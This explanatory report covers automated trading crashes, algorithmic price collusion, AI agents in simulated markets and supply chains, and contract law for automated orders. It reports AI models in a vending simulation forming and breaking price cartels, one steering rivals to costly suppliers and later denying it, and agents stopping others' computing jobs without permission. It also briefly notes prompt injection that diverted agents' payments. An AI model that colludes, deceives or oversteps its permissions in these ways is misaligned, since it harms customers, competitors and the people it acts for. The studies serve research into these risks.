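At 2:32 that afternoon, an investment fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This description comes from a joint account that the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published that September.

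High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. In one period of 14 seconds they accounted for about half of all trading in the contract, yet increased their holdings by only about 200 contracts. The fund's program counted this trading as volume. For example, if the market trades 100,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If traders then resell the same contracts so often that volume doubles, it sells 18,000, although no new investor has bought any. The program finished its sale in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

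The futures price began to recover after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, but many individual shares kept falling for some minutes. Some sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from normal.

How much the fund's program contributed to the fall is disputed. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with trying to push prices down that day by placing large sell orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not set off the fall but made it worse. On any of these accounts, programs spread the fall through the market before most people could have understood it.

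The brokerage firm Knight Capital got into trouble through its own software alone. On 1 August 2012, it started using new software to send customers' orders to the exchanges. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied the new code to only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new software triggered an old function that Knight had stopped using years before. This function no longer tracked whether an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

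In 45 minutes Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When staff did intervene, they didn't yet know what was wrong. They removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, and those servers then began to malfunction in the same way.

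These losses are real, but automated trading also has real benefits. One is a smaller spread, the gap between the price at which an investor can buy a share and the price at which they can sell it. If a share costs $50.05 to buy and sells for $50.00, an investor who buys it and immediately sells it loses five cents. Programs narrow this gap by competing to offer slightly better prices.

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, found good evidence that automated trading narrowed the spread between buying and selling prices, mainly for large companies' shares. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to send out its best prices automatically, which made automated trading easier. It introduced the change for different shares at different times, so the researchers could compare shares before and after it. They studied fairly calm years, though,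 and cautioned that the benefit might not hold in turbulent markets. An investor may gain a few cents on almost every ordinary day but find that the programs offering those good prices have withdrawn on a day like 6 May 2010.

### Why undercutting doesn't always pay

The Flash Crash was an accident. Programs can also settle on prices that favor sellers and keep charging them, which is harder to notice because nothing appears to have gone wrong.

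Take three vending machines on one street. The owners buy drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and all three sell them for $2.15. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day between them and always choose the cheapest machine:

- If all three keep to $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day.
- If one drops to $2.14, it sells all 90 and earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 that day, a gain of $38.10.
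- If the others retaliate and everyone ends up at $1.60, each earns 30 × $0.10 = $3.00 a day, which is $16.50 less than before.

Three days of such a price war cost the cheat 3 × $16.50 = $49.50, more than it gained. So a seller who expects retaliation may do better to keep the price up, even without an agreement. If the others react slowly or not at all, the seller makes more money by cheating.

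Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would discover this by themselves. Each program kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price, given the prices in the previous round. It first tried prices largely at random, updated its estimates from the results, and gradually settled on the prices that had done best. The programs could not send messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

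They measured profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under full competition and 100% is the profit the sellers would make if one company owned them all. The programs typically reached 70% to 90%. To find out how, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and then both raised their prices back towards the old level over several rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is what keeps a human cartel together.

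The weakness of this result is that the programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would last 57 years. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but real rivals might respond differently from the simulated ones. Collusion also weakened as the number of sellers grew.

Language models need much less practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes a similar market in which agents based on GPT-4 set prices for two sellers. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw past prices and its own results, wrote notes for itself and chose a price. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and their instructions did not mention collusion.

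Small differences in the wording of instructions had a large effect on prices. Agents whose instructions stressed long-term profit charged more than agents whose instructions also said that a lower price usually sells more, although both groups charged above the competitive level. Notes by the higher-priced agents often included concerns about starting a price war. An owner could therefore unknowingly raise prices across a market by including a harmless-looking sentence in an agent's instructions.

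Both experiments took place in simulated markets. The best evidence from a real one comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that stations that adopted the software increased their profit margins only if they had competitors nearby. In places with just two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted it. Better forecasts of demand should have helped a station with no competitor too, so this pattern points to weaker competition. An earlier version of the study found that the increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit programs that slowly learned not to undercut each other. But the researchers could not see the software's code, and they had to infer from sudden changes in pricing which stations used it.

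Software can also carry out a price agreement that people have made. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers. This was an ordinary cartel because the sellers had made the agreement themselves. They used pricing programs to check and change prices in line with it.

### Truces between vending machines

AI agents can also agree on a price by writing to each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of the vending simulation, rival models can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

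In the July 2026 round, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed and wrote to each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The vending machine prices above come from this round. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which all three models were paying $1.50 a bottle and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, promising that they would all sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

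TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across the runs, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. The models could report problems to a management address, but every message got the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing followed. Opus 5 didn't benefit much from its conduct, since Sol won the round while paying customers $655 in refunds, compared with $8.54 from Opus 5.

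How readily a model joins a cartel varies a lot, even between models from one company:

| Arena round | Models | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and others | Opus 4.6 organised a cartel |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 proposed cartels; Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 refused |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
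| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

In the February round, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and Opus 4.6 congratulated itself that its coordination had worked. *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the model also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied this months later. When rivals ran short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

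Fable 5 went further in its planning. It considered turning a rival into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies, so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In one run it described price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It finished last in the Arena, behind both models that had never proposed a cartel.

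Five games are too few to support much of a conclusion, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. That is still a small number of runs. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But the share of its emails that dealt with coordination was also more than twice that of Opus 4.8, which is harder to explain by the number of emails it sent.

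By September the models' behaviour had changed again. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and that its two competitors did not collude either. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Capable models therefore do not inevitably form cartels when they compete for profit. However, a company that replaces one version of a model with the next may get quite different behaviour towards its competitors without changing its instructions.

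The broken truces are good for customers, because a cartel that collapses after a day costs them little. Human cartels are also hard to sustain, because members can't ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement. Traders in the Arena have another reason to cheat, since they all know that the year will end and that nobody can retaliate after the last day.

Smart contracts might remove part of this protection. Schrepel (2019), in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, argued that cartel members could use them to enforce a deal without having to trust each other. For example, each vending machine owner could lock up a $1,000 deposit, and an oracle could report everyone's prices. Anyone who sold below $2.15 would lose the deposit to the others, so a cheat would gain $38.10 but lose $1,000. This argument was not tested in the Arena, where no agent had such a tool. The oracle would need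 reliable price data, and investigators could read the contract if it were on a public blockchain.

### A hundred restaurants and the first reply

Buyers have agents too, which in principle should make a cartel harder to sustain. A person who wants dinner may look at three menus, but a program could get a price from every restaurant in town.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to test how well software agents trade. Each customer had an assistant agent and each business had a service agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A typical customer wanted one to three dishes from a Mexican restaurant with certain amenities, such as outdoor seating and live music. The assistant searched for restaurants, asked them questions, received offers and paid. A second set of experiments used building contractors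 instead of restaurants.

The score for each purchase was:

customer's gain = value of the order × fit − price paid

Fit is 1 if the order includes every dish and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. The order's value is twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes cost $11 on average, the order is worth $22, and a customer who pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12. If the customer asked for live music and the restaurant has none, the customer loses the whole $10, even if the food is good.

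When the search tool gave assistants the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. When the assistants had to write their own queries for an ordinary search, the stronger models did worse but still beat a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without knowing about the amenities. This supports the idea that assistants can find better deals by asking about details that a menu doesn't show.

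When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't increase its customers' gain.

This is probably because the assistants rarely waited to compare offers. They chose the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues describe the business that answers first as having a 10 to 30 times advantage, although in the smallest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, the advantage was 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%). The order of the search results had much less effect on the stronger models.

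This may overstate the harm. The search-order test used three identical businesses, and if the offers in the timing test were just as alike, a customer lost nothing by taking the first. In an ordinary market, though, a restaurant that replies slowly may be cheaper. If agents always accept the first reply, a restaurant owner gains more by replying faster than by improving the food or lowering prices. An assistant could avoid this fairly easily by waiting for, say, five offers or one minute before choosing.

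Businesses in the simulation could also try to manipulate the assistants with false awards, invented reviews, rumours of food poisoning at competitors, or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the manipulator after a prompt injection. Such manipulation harms customers and also honest restaurants, which lose sales to a competitor that has only written a more aggressive description of itself.

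All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose more patiently. The businesses and customers were invented, and the agents could not learn from one purchase to the next, whereas a real customer who got a bad meal would go somewhere else next time.

### When everyone brings their own agent

Agents can produce poor results without manipulation or even competition for customers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied cases where people share something limited, such as a budget or a calendar. It compared giving each person their own agent to get what they need with having a single agent, the coordinator, serve everybody. The study used five recent models and 77 scenarios in four settings. None of the settings was a market, but agents in a market also compete for limited goods on behalf of different people.

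In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. With Claude Sonnet 5, the results in the same three arrangements were 32%, 12% and 2%.

More agents were inactive in larger teams. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's agents, 82% did something in teams of four but only 25% in teams of sixteen. The GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times in a run, while Opus 5 never did so. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, because stopping an unimportant job frees money for an important one, though the person whose job was stopped would probably not see this as an improvement.

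Letting agents message each other did not always improve results. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, an agent for each urgent patient had to find an appointment and rebook whoever it displaced. Opus 5's agents succeeded in 81.0% of cases when they could not message each other and 69.5% when they could. They could read shared notes about the patients either way.

When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. This shows that separate agents need not be worse than a coordinator, but not that they are better, because the coordinator had not received these instructions.

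In the setting closest to a purchase, 4 to 16 people shared a food order with a spending limit or split the cost of a holiday rental. One of them had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A coordinator met that request about twice as often as a team of separate agents did.

The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of cases, but had read it before paying in only 47% to 67%, because it could check out without reading its messages. The group got the order right in 56% to 68% of cases when that agent had read the request before paying, and in 19% to 36% when it had not.

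The researchers then repeated orders that had failed, with different remedies. Because results vary from run to run, simply trying again fixed some of them:

| Remedy | Failed orders fixed, Opus 5 | Failed orders fixed, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Try again with no change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Let only one lead agent check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Block checkout until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
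| Block checkout, add notes to each item and have its owner confirm | 78.9% | 72.0% |

A lead agent with authority over the rest did not help with the food orders, although it had raised the scores of the teams with the computing budget, where somebody had to decide which jobs came first. A simple rule in the checkout software worked much better for the food orders.

Many real markets can't use a coordinator. Colleagues who share a budget can hand it to one agent, but competing shops that let one agent set all their prices would be forming a cartel. A checkout rule avoids this problem because it only makes an agent read its messages before it pays, leaving every buyer and seller free to choose.

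## How do errors spread along an automated supply chain?

In a supply chain, a shop buys from a wholesaler, which buys from a distributor, which buys from a factory. Each firm learns what customers want mainly from the orders it receives. If a shop's software orders too much, the wholesaler can't tell the mistake from real demand, so its own software plans for more orders of that size.

Orders tend to vary more than sales even when nobody makes a mistake. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed this with Pampers diapers. Consumers bought them at a fairly constant rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers rose and fell, and wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more. The executives called this increase in variation the bullwhip effect.

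### Why orders swing more than sales

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, start from a case with no bullwhip effect. A shop keeps a fixed target stock, its supplier never runs out, each order costs nothing to place, and prices never change. The shop then simply reorders what it sold last week, so its orders vary exactly as much as its sales. Each of the four causes they identify breaks one of these conditions:

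- **Forecasting:** After a good week the shop expects more good weeks, so it replaces what it sold and also raises its target.
- **Shortages:** A shop that needs 100 boxes and expects to receive half of its order asks for 200.
- **Batching:** To save on delivery costs, a shop that sells 100 boxes a week orders 400 every fourth week, and the supplier sees three weeks of nothing followed by a rush.
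- **Price changes:** Shops stock up during a promotion and then order little for weeks.

All of this is sensible behaviour for each firm, but an older explanation blames poor judgement. In experiments John Sterman ran in 1989, participants forgot about goods they had ordered but not yet received, and kept ordering more. If poor judgement is the cause, a better decision maker should cure the problem, but if the cause is the way firms forecast and trade, even flawless software will produce it. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), later experiments by Croson and Donohue partly support both views, because the effect shrank but did not disappear when participants could see each other's stock.

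### How a good week becomes a flood of orders

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much forecasting alone contributes to the bullwhip effect. In their model, a shop predicts weekly sales by averaging sales over the last p weeks. It keeps enough stock, on the shelf or on order, to cover L weeks, where L is the lead time, defined here as the delivery time plus one week. With L = 2, goods ordered on a Friday evening arrive on the Monday of the week after next.

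Suppose a shop aims to stock twice its average weekly sales over the last five weeks. It normally sells 100 boxes a week, so its target is 200. One week it sells 150, which raises the average to 110 and the target to 220. The shop therefore orders 170 boxes, 150 to replace what it sold and 20 to reach the new target. If every firm up the chain applies the same rule to the orders it receives, the wholesaler orders 198 boxes, the distributor 237 and the factory 292.

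The swing reverses five weeks later, when the good week drops out of the shop's average. The shop orders only 80 boxes and the wholesaler 44, while the distributor would send back about 18. The model allows free returns, which real suppliers rarely do. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by the same researchers, reports that simulations without free returns gave similar results.

The shop's order each week therefore has two parts:

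order = (1 + L/p) × latest week's sales − (L/p) × sales in the week that drops out

If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of the orders, which measures how widely they spread around their average, is at least this large:

order variance ÷ sales variance ≥ (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 5, this gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. This is a minimum because the shop may also adjust its safety stock, which adds variation.

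If each firm sees only the orders from the firm below it, the minimum multiplies at each level. If the shop shares its sales figures, every firm can forecast from the same steady numbers. Simchi-Levi, in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, gives formulas for both cases, and with the same L and p they produce these results:

| Orders placed by | Variance compared with sales, no sharing | Variance compared with sales, shared sales data |
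|---|---|---|
| Shop | At least 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | At least 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | At least 9.53 | 6.28 |
| Factory | At least 20.2 | 9.32 |

Variance uses squared differences, so a ratio of 20 means that a typical swing in the factory's orders is about 4.5 times as large as a typical swing in sales. Sharing lowers this to about three times. Swings still grow along the chain because each firm changes its target whenever the forecast changes.

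In this example, averaging sales over a longer period helps more than sharing data. If every firm averaged over 20 weeks instead of five, the minimum at the factory would fall from 20.2 to about 2.2, even without shared data. But the firms would be slow to notice a lasting change in sales. A program that bases its forecast on the last few days, just because fresh data are available, may do more harm than one that uses a longer period.

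A large variance in orders is not always expensive. *Binomial Smoothing for Inventory and Information Control in Supply Chains* (2026) cites earlier research that distinguishes variable orders from uncertain ones. A factory can plan for a large order that it knows will arrive on the last Friday of every month, but a smaller, unexpected order may require overtime.

### AI agents play the Beer Game

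The Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, shows the bullwhip effect. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide only how much to order. They pay for stock they hold and pay more for orders they can't fill. Deliveries take weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave all four roles to AI agents. They ran a 25-week game 30 times for each model and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 groups. Older models had about twice the students' costs. Without extra help, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small Chinese model, were 77% lower. Qwen had the lowest costs, 80% below the students', when it was given a spending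 limit and shared sales data. The students apparently had neither aid, so the results without help are the fairer comparison.

Sharing more information did not always help. When a central program told every agent what customers had bought that week, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen. When it added five weeks of history and an analysis of how much sales varied, the older GPT-4o mini improved greatly, but the more advanced models did worse than with that week's figure alone. Information about stock, which had helped people in earlier experiments, helped the agents little and often made the swings larger.

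Some games also cost far more than the average. GPT-5 mini's games cost 3,927 on average, but the worst cost 8,644, even though every game had the same customers and the same instructions. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Small differences in an agent's early decisions change the stock and unfilled orders that the next agent sees, and the differences grow towards the factory and over time. These differences appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week.

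Asking the model the same question 100 times and taking its most common answer did not solve this. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable rule for managing stock, so repeating the question mostly repeats the poor reasoning. Training Qwen on simulated supply chains worked better, reducing the average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of the worst game from 2,847 to 1,353. A spending limit, which needs no training, cut GPT-5 mini's average cost by 25%, probably because an agent that has run out of stock can no longer place an enormous order.

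*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found a clear bullwhip effect in teams of AI agents, although their orders varied much less than people's. Sharing information reduced the effect in most of the groups.

### A warning that makes things worse

These games involve ordinary changes in sales. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested newer models with a possible disaster. The chain had a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, with a port between the factory and the importer. Customers bought an average of four units a day. On day 11, all four firms learned that an approaching typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port for three days. On day 15, a second notice raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Any closure began on day 17.

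The importer stood to lose about 3 × 4 = 12 units of supply, so at 50% its expected loss was six units. Joo and colleagues compared the agents with a standard stock rule that added a small reserve at the importer alone. The cheapest reserve they found was only half the expected loss. They also tested a rule that Sterman had estimated from human players, but not people themselves. Extra orders in the table are totals for all four firms when the second notice raised the chance of closure:

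| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered after the warning | Change in expected cost from having the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, half-size reserve | 593 | 7.0 | −7.8 |
| Human-like rule | 1,284 | 8.6 | −6.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169.4 |

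In normal weather, the chains run by each model cost less than those run by the human-like rule but more than those run by the standard one. The extra cost in the Opus and Sonnet chains came mostly from holding too much stock. There was no bullwhip effect, since the agents' orders varied less than customers' purchases.

The warning raised the average cost of all four AI chains, though for Terra and Sol the increase could be due to chance. Part of the problem was that in the Sol, Opus and Sonnet chains, the retailer and wholesaler both ordered extra, even though they don't buy through the port and had no reason to prepare. This moved goods away from the importer, the one firm that was about to lose its supply.

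In Sonnet's chain, only orders the importer placed on day 11 or 12 could get through the port in time, but the agents placed just 27% of their extra orders on those days. They also kept ordering during the closure, when nothing could arrive. When the port closed after the higher warning, the wholesaler's extra orders used up the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog of unfilled orders tripled. Like Sterman's players, Sonnet's agents took little account of goods already on the way, and at two of the four firms they ordered more when more goods were coming.

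Joo and colleagues' test covered only ten sequences of customer demand, one wording of the instructions and models set to a low level of reasoning, so small differences in its results are weak evidence. However, Opus and Sonnet did worse with the warning on all ten sequences, which is unlikely to be chance. Other tests are also small. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a pilot in which a fire destroys a supplier's stock, used only three demand sequences, and its results varied widely between them.

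### Running out of money before running out of goods

These simulations add to a score when a delivery is late, but no company in them goes bankrupt. Financial problems also spread along real supply chains, and automatic contracts can speed this up.

Suppose a small parts maker has $40,000 in the bank. It pays $15,000 in wages every Friday and expects $60,000 from customers in two weeks. On Monday its own supplier fails to deliver, so it misses deliveries to four customers, and each of their contracts has a $10,000 penalty for a missed delivery.

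With ordinary contracts, the customers send their claims and the parts maker disputes them or asks for time. Meanwhile, it pays two weeks' wages and receives the $60,000 it is owed, so it still has $30,000 after paying all four penalties. Automatic contracts that draw on its account take the $40,000 in penalties on Monday. The firm then can't pay its workers on Friday, even though it is still owed more than it needs. If they stop work, it misses more deliveries, and its customers may then deliver late and owe penalties to their own buyers.

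This example is hypothetical, and it assumes that penalties are automatic while customers still take weeks to pay. If the contracts had paid the parts maker on delivery, it would have had $100,000 on Monday and $60,000 after the penalties, enough for four weeks' wages. Automatic payment can therefore protect a small supplier, as long as the supplier gets paid as quickly as it has to pay others. However, a large buyer that writes the contract has an obvious reason to speed up only the penalties.

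### When every firm uses the same model

Errors can also add up to a larger total when firms share software, because the firms may all make the same error. Suppose 100 shops each order 100 boxes, and each order is typically wrong by 10. If the errors are independent, some shops order too much and others too little, so the errors partly cancel and the total is typically wrong by √100 × 10 = 100 boxes, or 1%. If all the shops make the same error, the total is typically wrong by 1,000 boxes, or 10%. The error that reaches the factory is then ten times as large, although no shop is less accurate.

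Even without AI, a shared weather warning or sales forecast can lead all the shops to raise or cut their orders together, just as a fault shared by three sensors defeats a majority vote among them. Chen and colleagues found that the minimum growth in order variance is the same for many shops as for one if they all use the same forecasting rule and have the same lead time.

In the typhoon experiment, one model ran all four firms in each chain, and every firm read the same warning. Joo and colleagues did not test a chain with several models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a shared model from that of a shared warning. However, the same warning cost the Sonnet chain about ten times as much as the Terra chain, so if an industry settled on one model, all its firms would share that model's tendencies.

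Two copies of a model can act differently, as the varying costs in the Beer Game show. These random differences partly cancel out across many firms, but a shared tendency to overreact to warnings does not. Using different models would help only if they had different weaknesses, and three of the four models in the typhoon test overreacted. The fourth ordered about as much extra as the full expected loss justified.

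### Two cyberattacks in 2025

Two attacks on large companies show how much real supply chains depend on ordering, payment and production systems. Human intruders reportedly carried out both, and neither attack depended on a smart contract or on a bad decision by an AI agent.

United Natural Foods (UNFI) supplies about 30,000 grocery stores in North America and buys from 11,000 suppliers, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). On 5 June 2025 it found intruders in its network, shut down computer systems and limited shipments. Claims Journal (2025) reported that some stores, including those of UNFI's customer Whole Foods, ran short of bread and ice cream. UNFI still had food and trucks, but it had lost its usual way of taking orders and deciding what to send where.

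UNFI kept some goods moving with manual workarounds. It was shipping from most of its warehouses again by 13 June and had restored its electronic ordering and invoicing by 26 June (UNFI, 2025). According to SecurityWeek, the company estimated that the attack reduced its annual sales by $350 million to $400 million, before any insurance payment.

The attack on car maker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) did more damage and mainly hurt its suppliers. From early September, the attack stopped production for more than a month at British factories that normally build about 1,000 cars a day. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to a loose hacking group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters.

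The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body funded by the insurance industry, estimated that the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Hallam (2025), in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*, notes that some small suppliers depended on JLR for almost all their income. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, largely to help its suppliers.

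JLR stopped ordering parts from these suppliers and also fell behind in paying for parts it had already received. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), published on 25 September, described a backlog of supplier payments that the company was trying to clear. The company had set up a manual payment system in the meantime (JLR, 2025), and its automated one returned only in the week of 7 October. JLR normally pays 60 days after an invoice, but it offered important suppliers most of their money shortly after an order, up to 120 days sooner than usual. The case involved no automatic penalty, but it shows that late payments can threaten firms even when their products are good.

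*Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group* (Martin) reports that Will Mayes, the centre's chief executive, contrasted the JLR case with attacks that spread through shared software. In the JLR case, one manufacturer's failure alone disrupted thousands of businesses whose own computers had not been attacked. An AI purchasing agent that stopped ordering because of a fault could have a similar effect, though replacing one agent would probably be easier than rebuilding a whole network after an attack.

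Both companies could fall back on people who still knew how to take an order or pay an invoice by hand, but the manual work was slow, and UNFI expected to handle more goods once electronic ordering returned. Falling back on staff may become harder as agents take over more of the work. If an agent has chosen the suppliers and negotiated the prices for several years, the remaining staff may not know whom to call or what the company agreed to pay. Neither case is evidence that staff had already lost such knowledge.

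### Can automation absorb shocks instead?

Software can also make a chain steadier. It can record a sale within seconds, send the figure to every supplier, and find another route when a port closes. In the model by Chen and colleagues, if shorter lead times reduced L from 2 to 1 at every firm, the minimum variance at the factory would fall from 20.2 to 4.8 times that of sales. Sharing sales data as well would lower it to 3.9. Software can shorten the time spent on paperwork and approvals, but not the time a ship takes to cross the ocean.

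The simulations support the claim for routine orders. Under normal weather in the typhoon test, the human-like rule produced factory orders with 3.76 times the variance of customer demand. The standard rule, which uses no AI model, kept the ratio between 1.06 and 1.19 at every firm. These results are good evidence for careful automation but weaker evidence for replacing a working stock program with an AI agent.

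The evidence for early warnings is mixed because faster information helps only a buyer that reacts in proportion to it. Across 1,000 simulated demand sequences, the standard rule with a half-size reserve saved about 11% of the typhoon's expected cost. With a reserve four times that size, reacting to the warning cost far more than it saved.

Neither the typhoon simulation nor the Beer Game tests rerouting, because the simulation has one factory and one port, and the game has one supplier at each level. An agent that could find another port within minutes might well have prevented the importer's shortage. But if every importer's agent chose the same port, the queue would move there. Sharing sales data also depends on cooperation between firms, and TradeLens closed for lack of it.

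## Who is bound, and who pays, when no human approved the contract?

When a program places an order that its owner regrets, the seller still expects payment. A court may have to decide whether the order created a contract that binds the owner, and who finally bears the loss. The loss may fall on someone who never dealt with the seller, such as the maker of a faulty sensor.

### Contracts that nobody read

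Courts generally judge agreement by what each side said and did rather than by private thoughts, which makes it easier to apply contract law to machines. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and that the driver accepts by putting the money in, even if nobody else is there.

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, reproduced in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A contract also requires intention, which, according to the drafters' official comments, comes from the way people program and use the machine. One of their examples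 is a computer that orders goods when stock reaches a set level. The order is treated as the computer owner's, so the owner of the ADEPT washer would have to pay for its detergent.

The Act also protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a machine. If a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 and the seller's program offers no chance to correct the number, the customer can cancel by promptly reporting the error and returning the goods, as long as they have not benefited from them. Sellers can't remove this right in their terms, but they can avoid these cancellations by adding a confirmation screen where customers can correct mistakes.

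This protection doesn't cover mistakes by the customer's own software. A buyer whose agent orders 1,000 by mistake must rely on the general law of mistake, which helps only in narrow circumstances. An American café whose agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as Mona did in Stockholm, would probably have to pay for them.

The drafters of 1999 assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions. They foresaw software that learns and writes its own instructions, but left it to the courts to adapt the law. A newer text covers such software directly. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, published a Model Law on Automated Contracting that it had adopted in July 2024. It is a template, so it has legal force only where a country enacts it. Its main rules are:

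- A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it, because its terms are in computer code, or because they depend on changing data such as an oracle's price.
- The parties can agree whose action a program's output counts as. If they have not, it counts as the action of the person who used the program for that purpose.
- An unexpected result does not change whose action it was.

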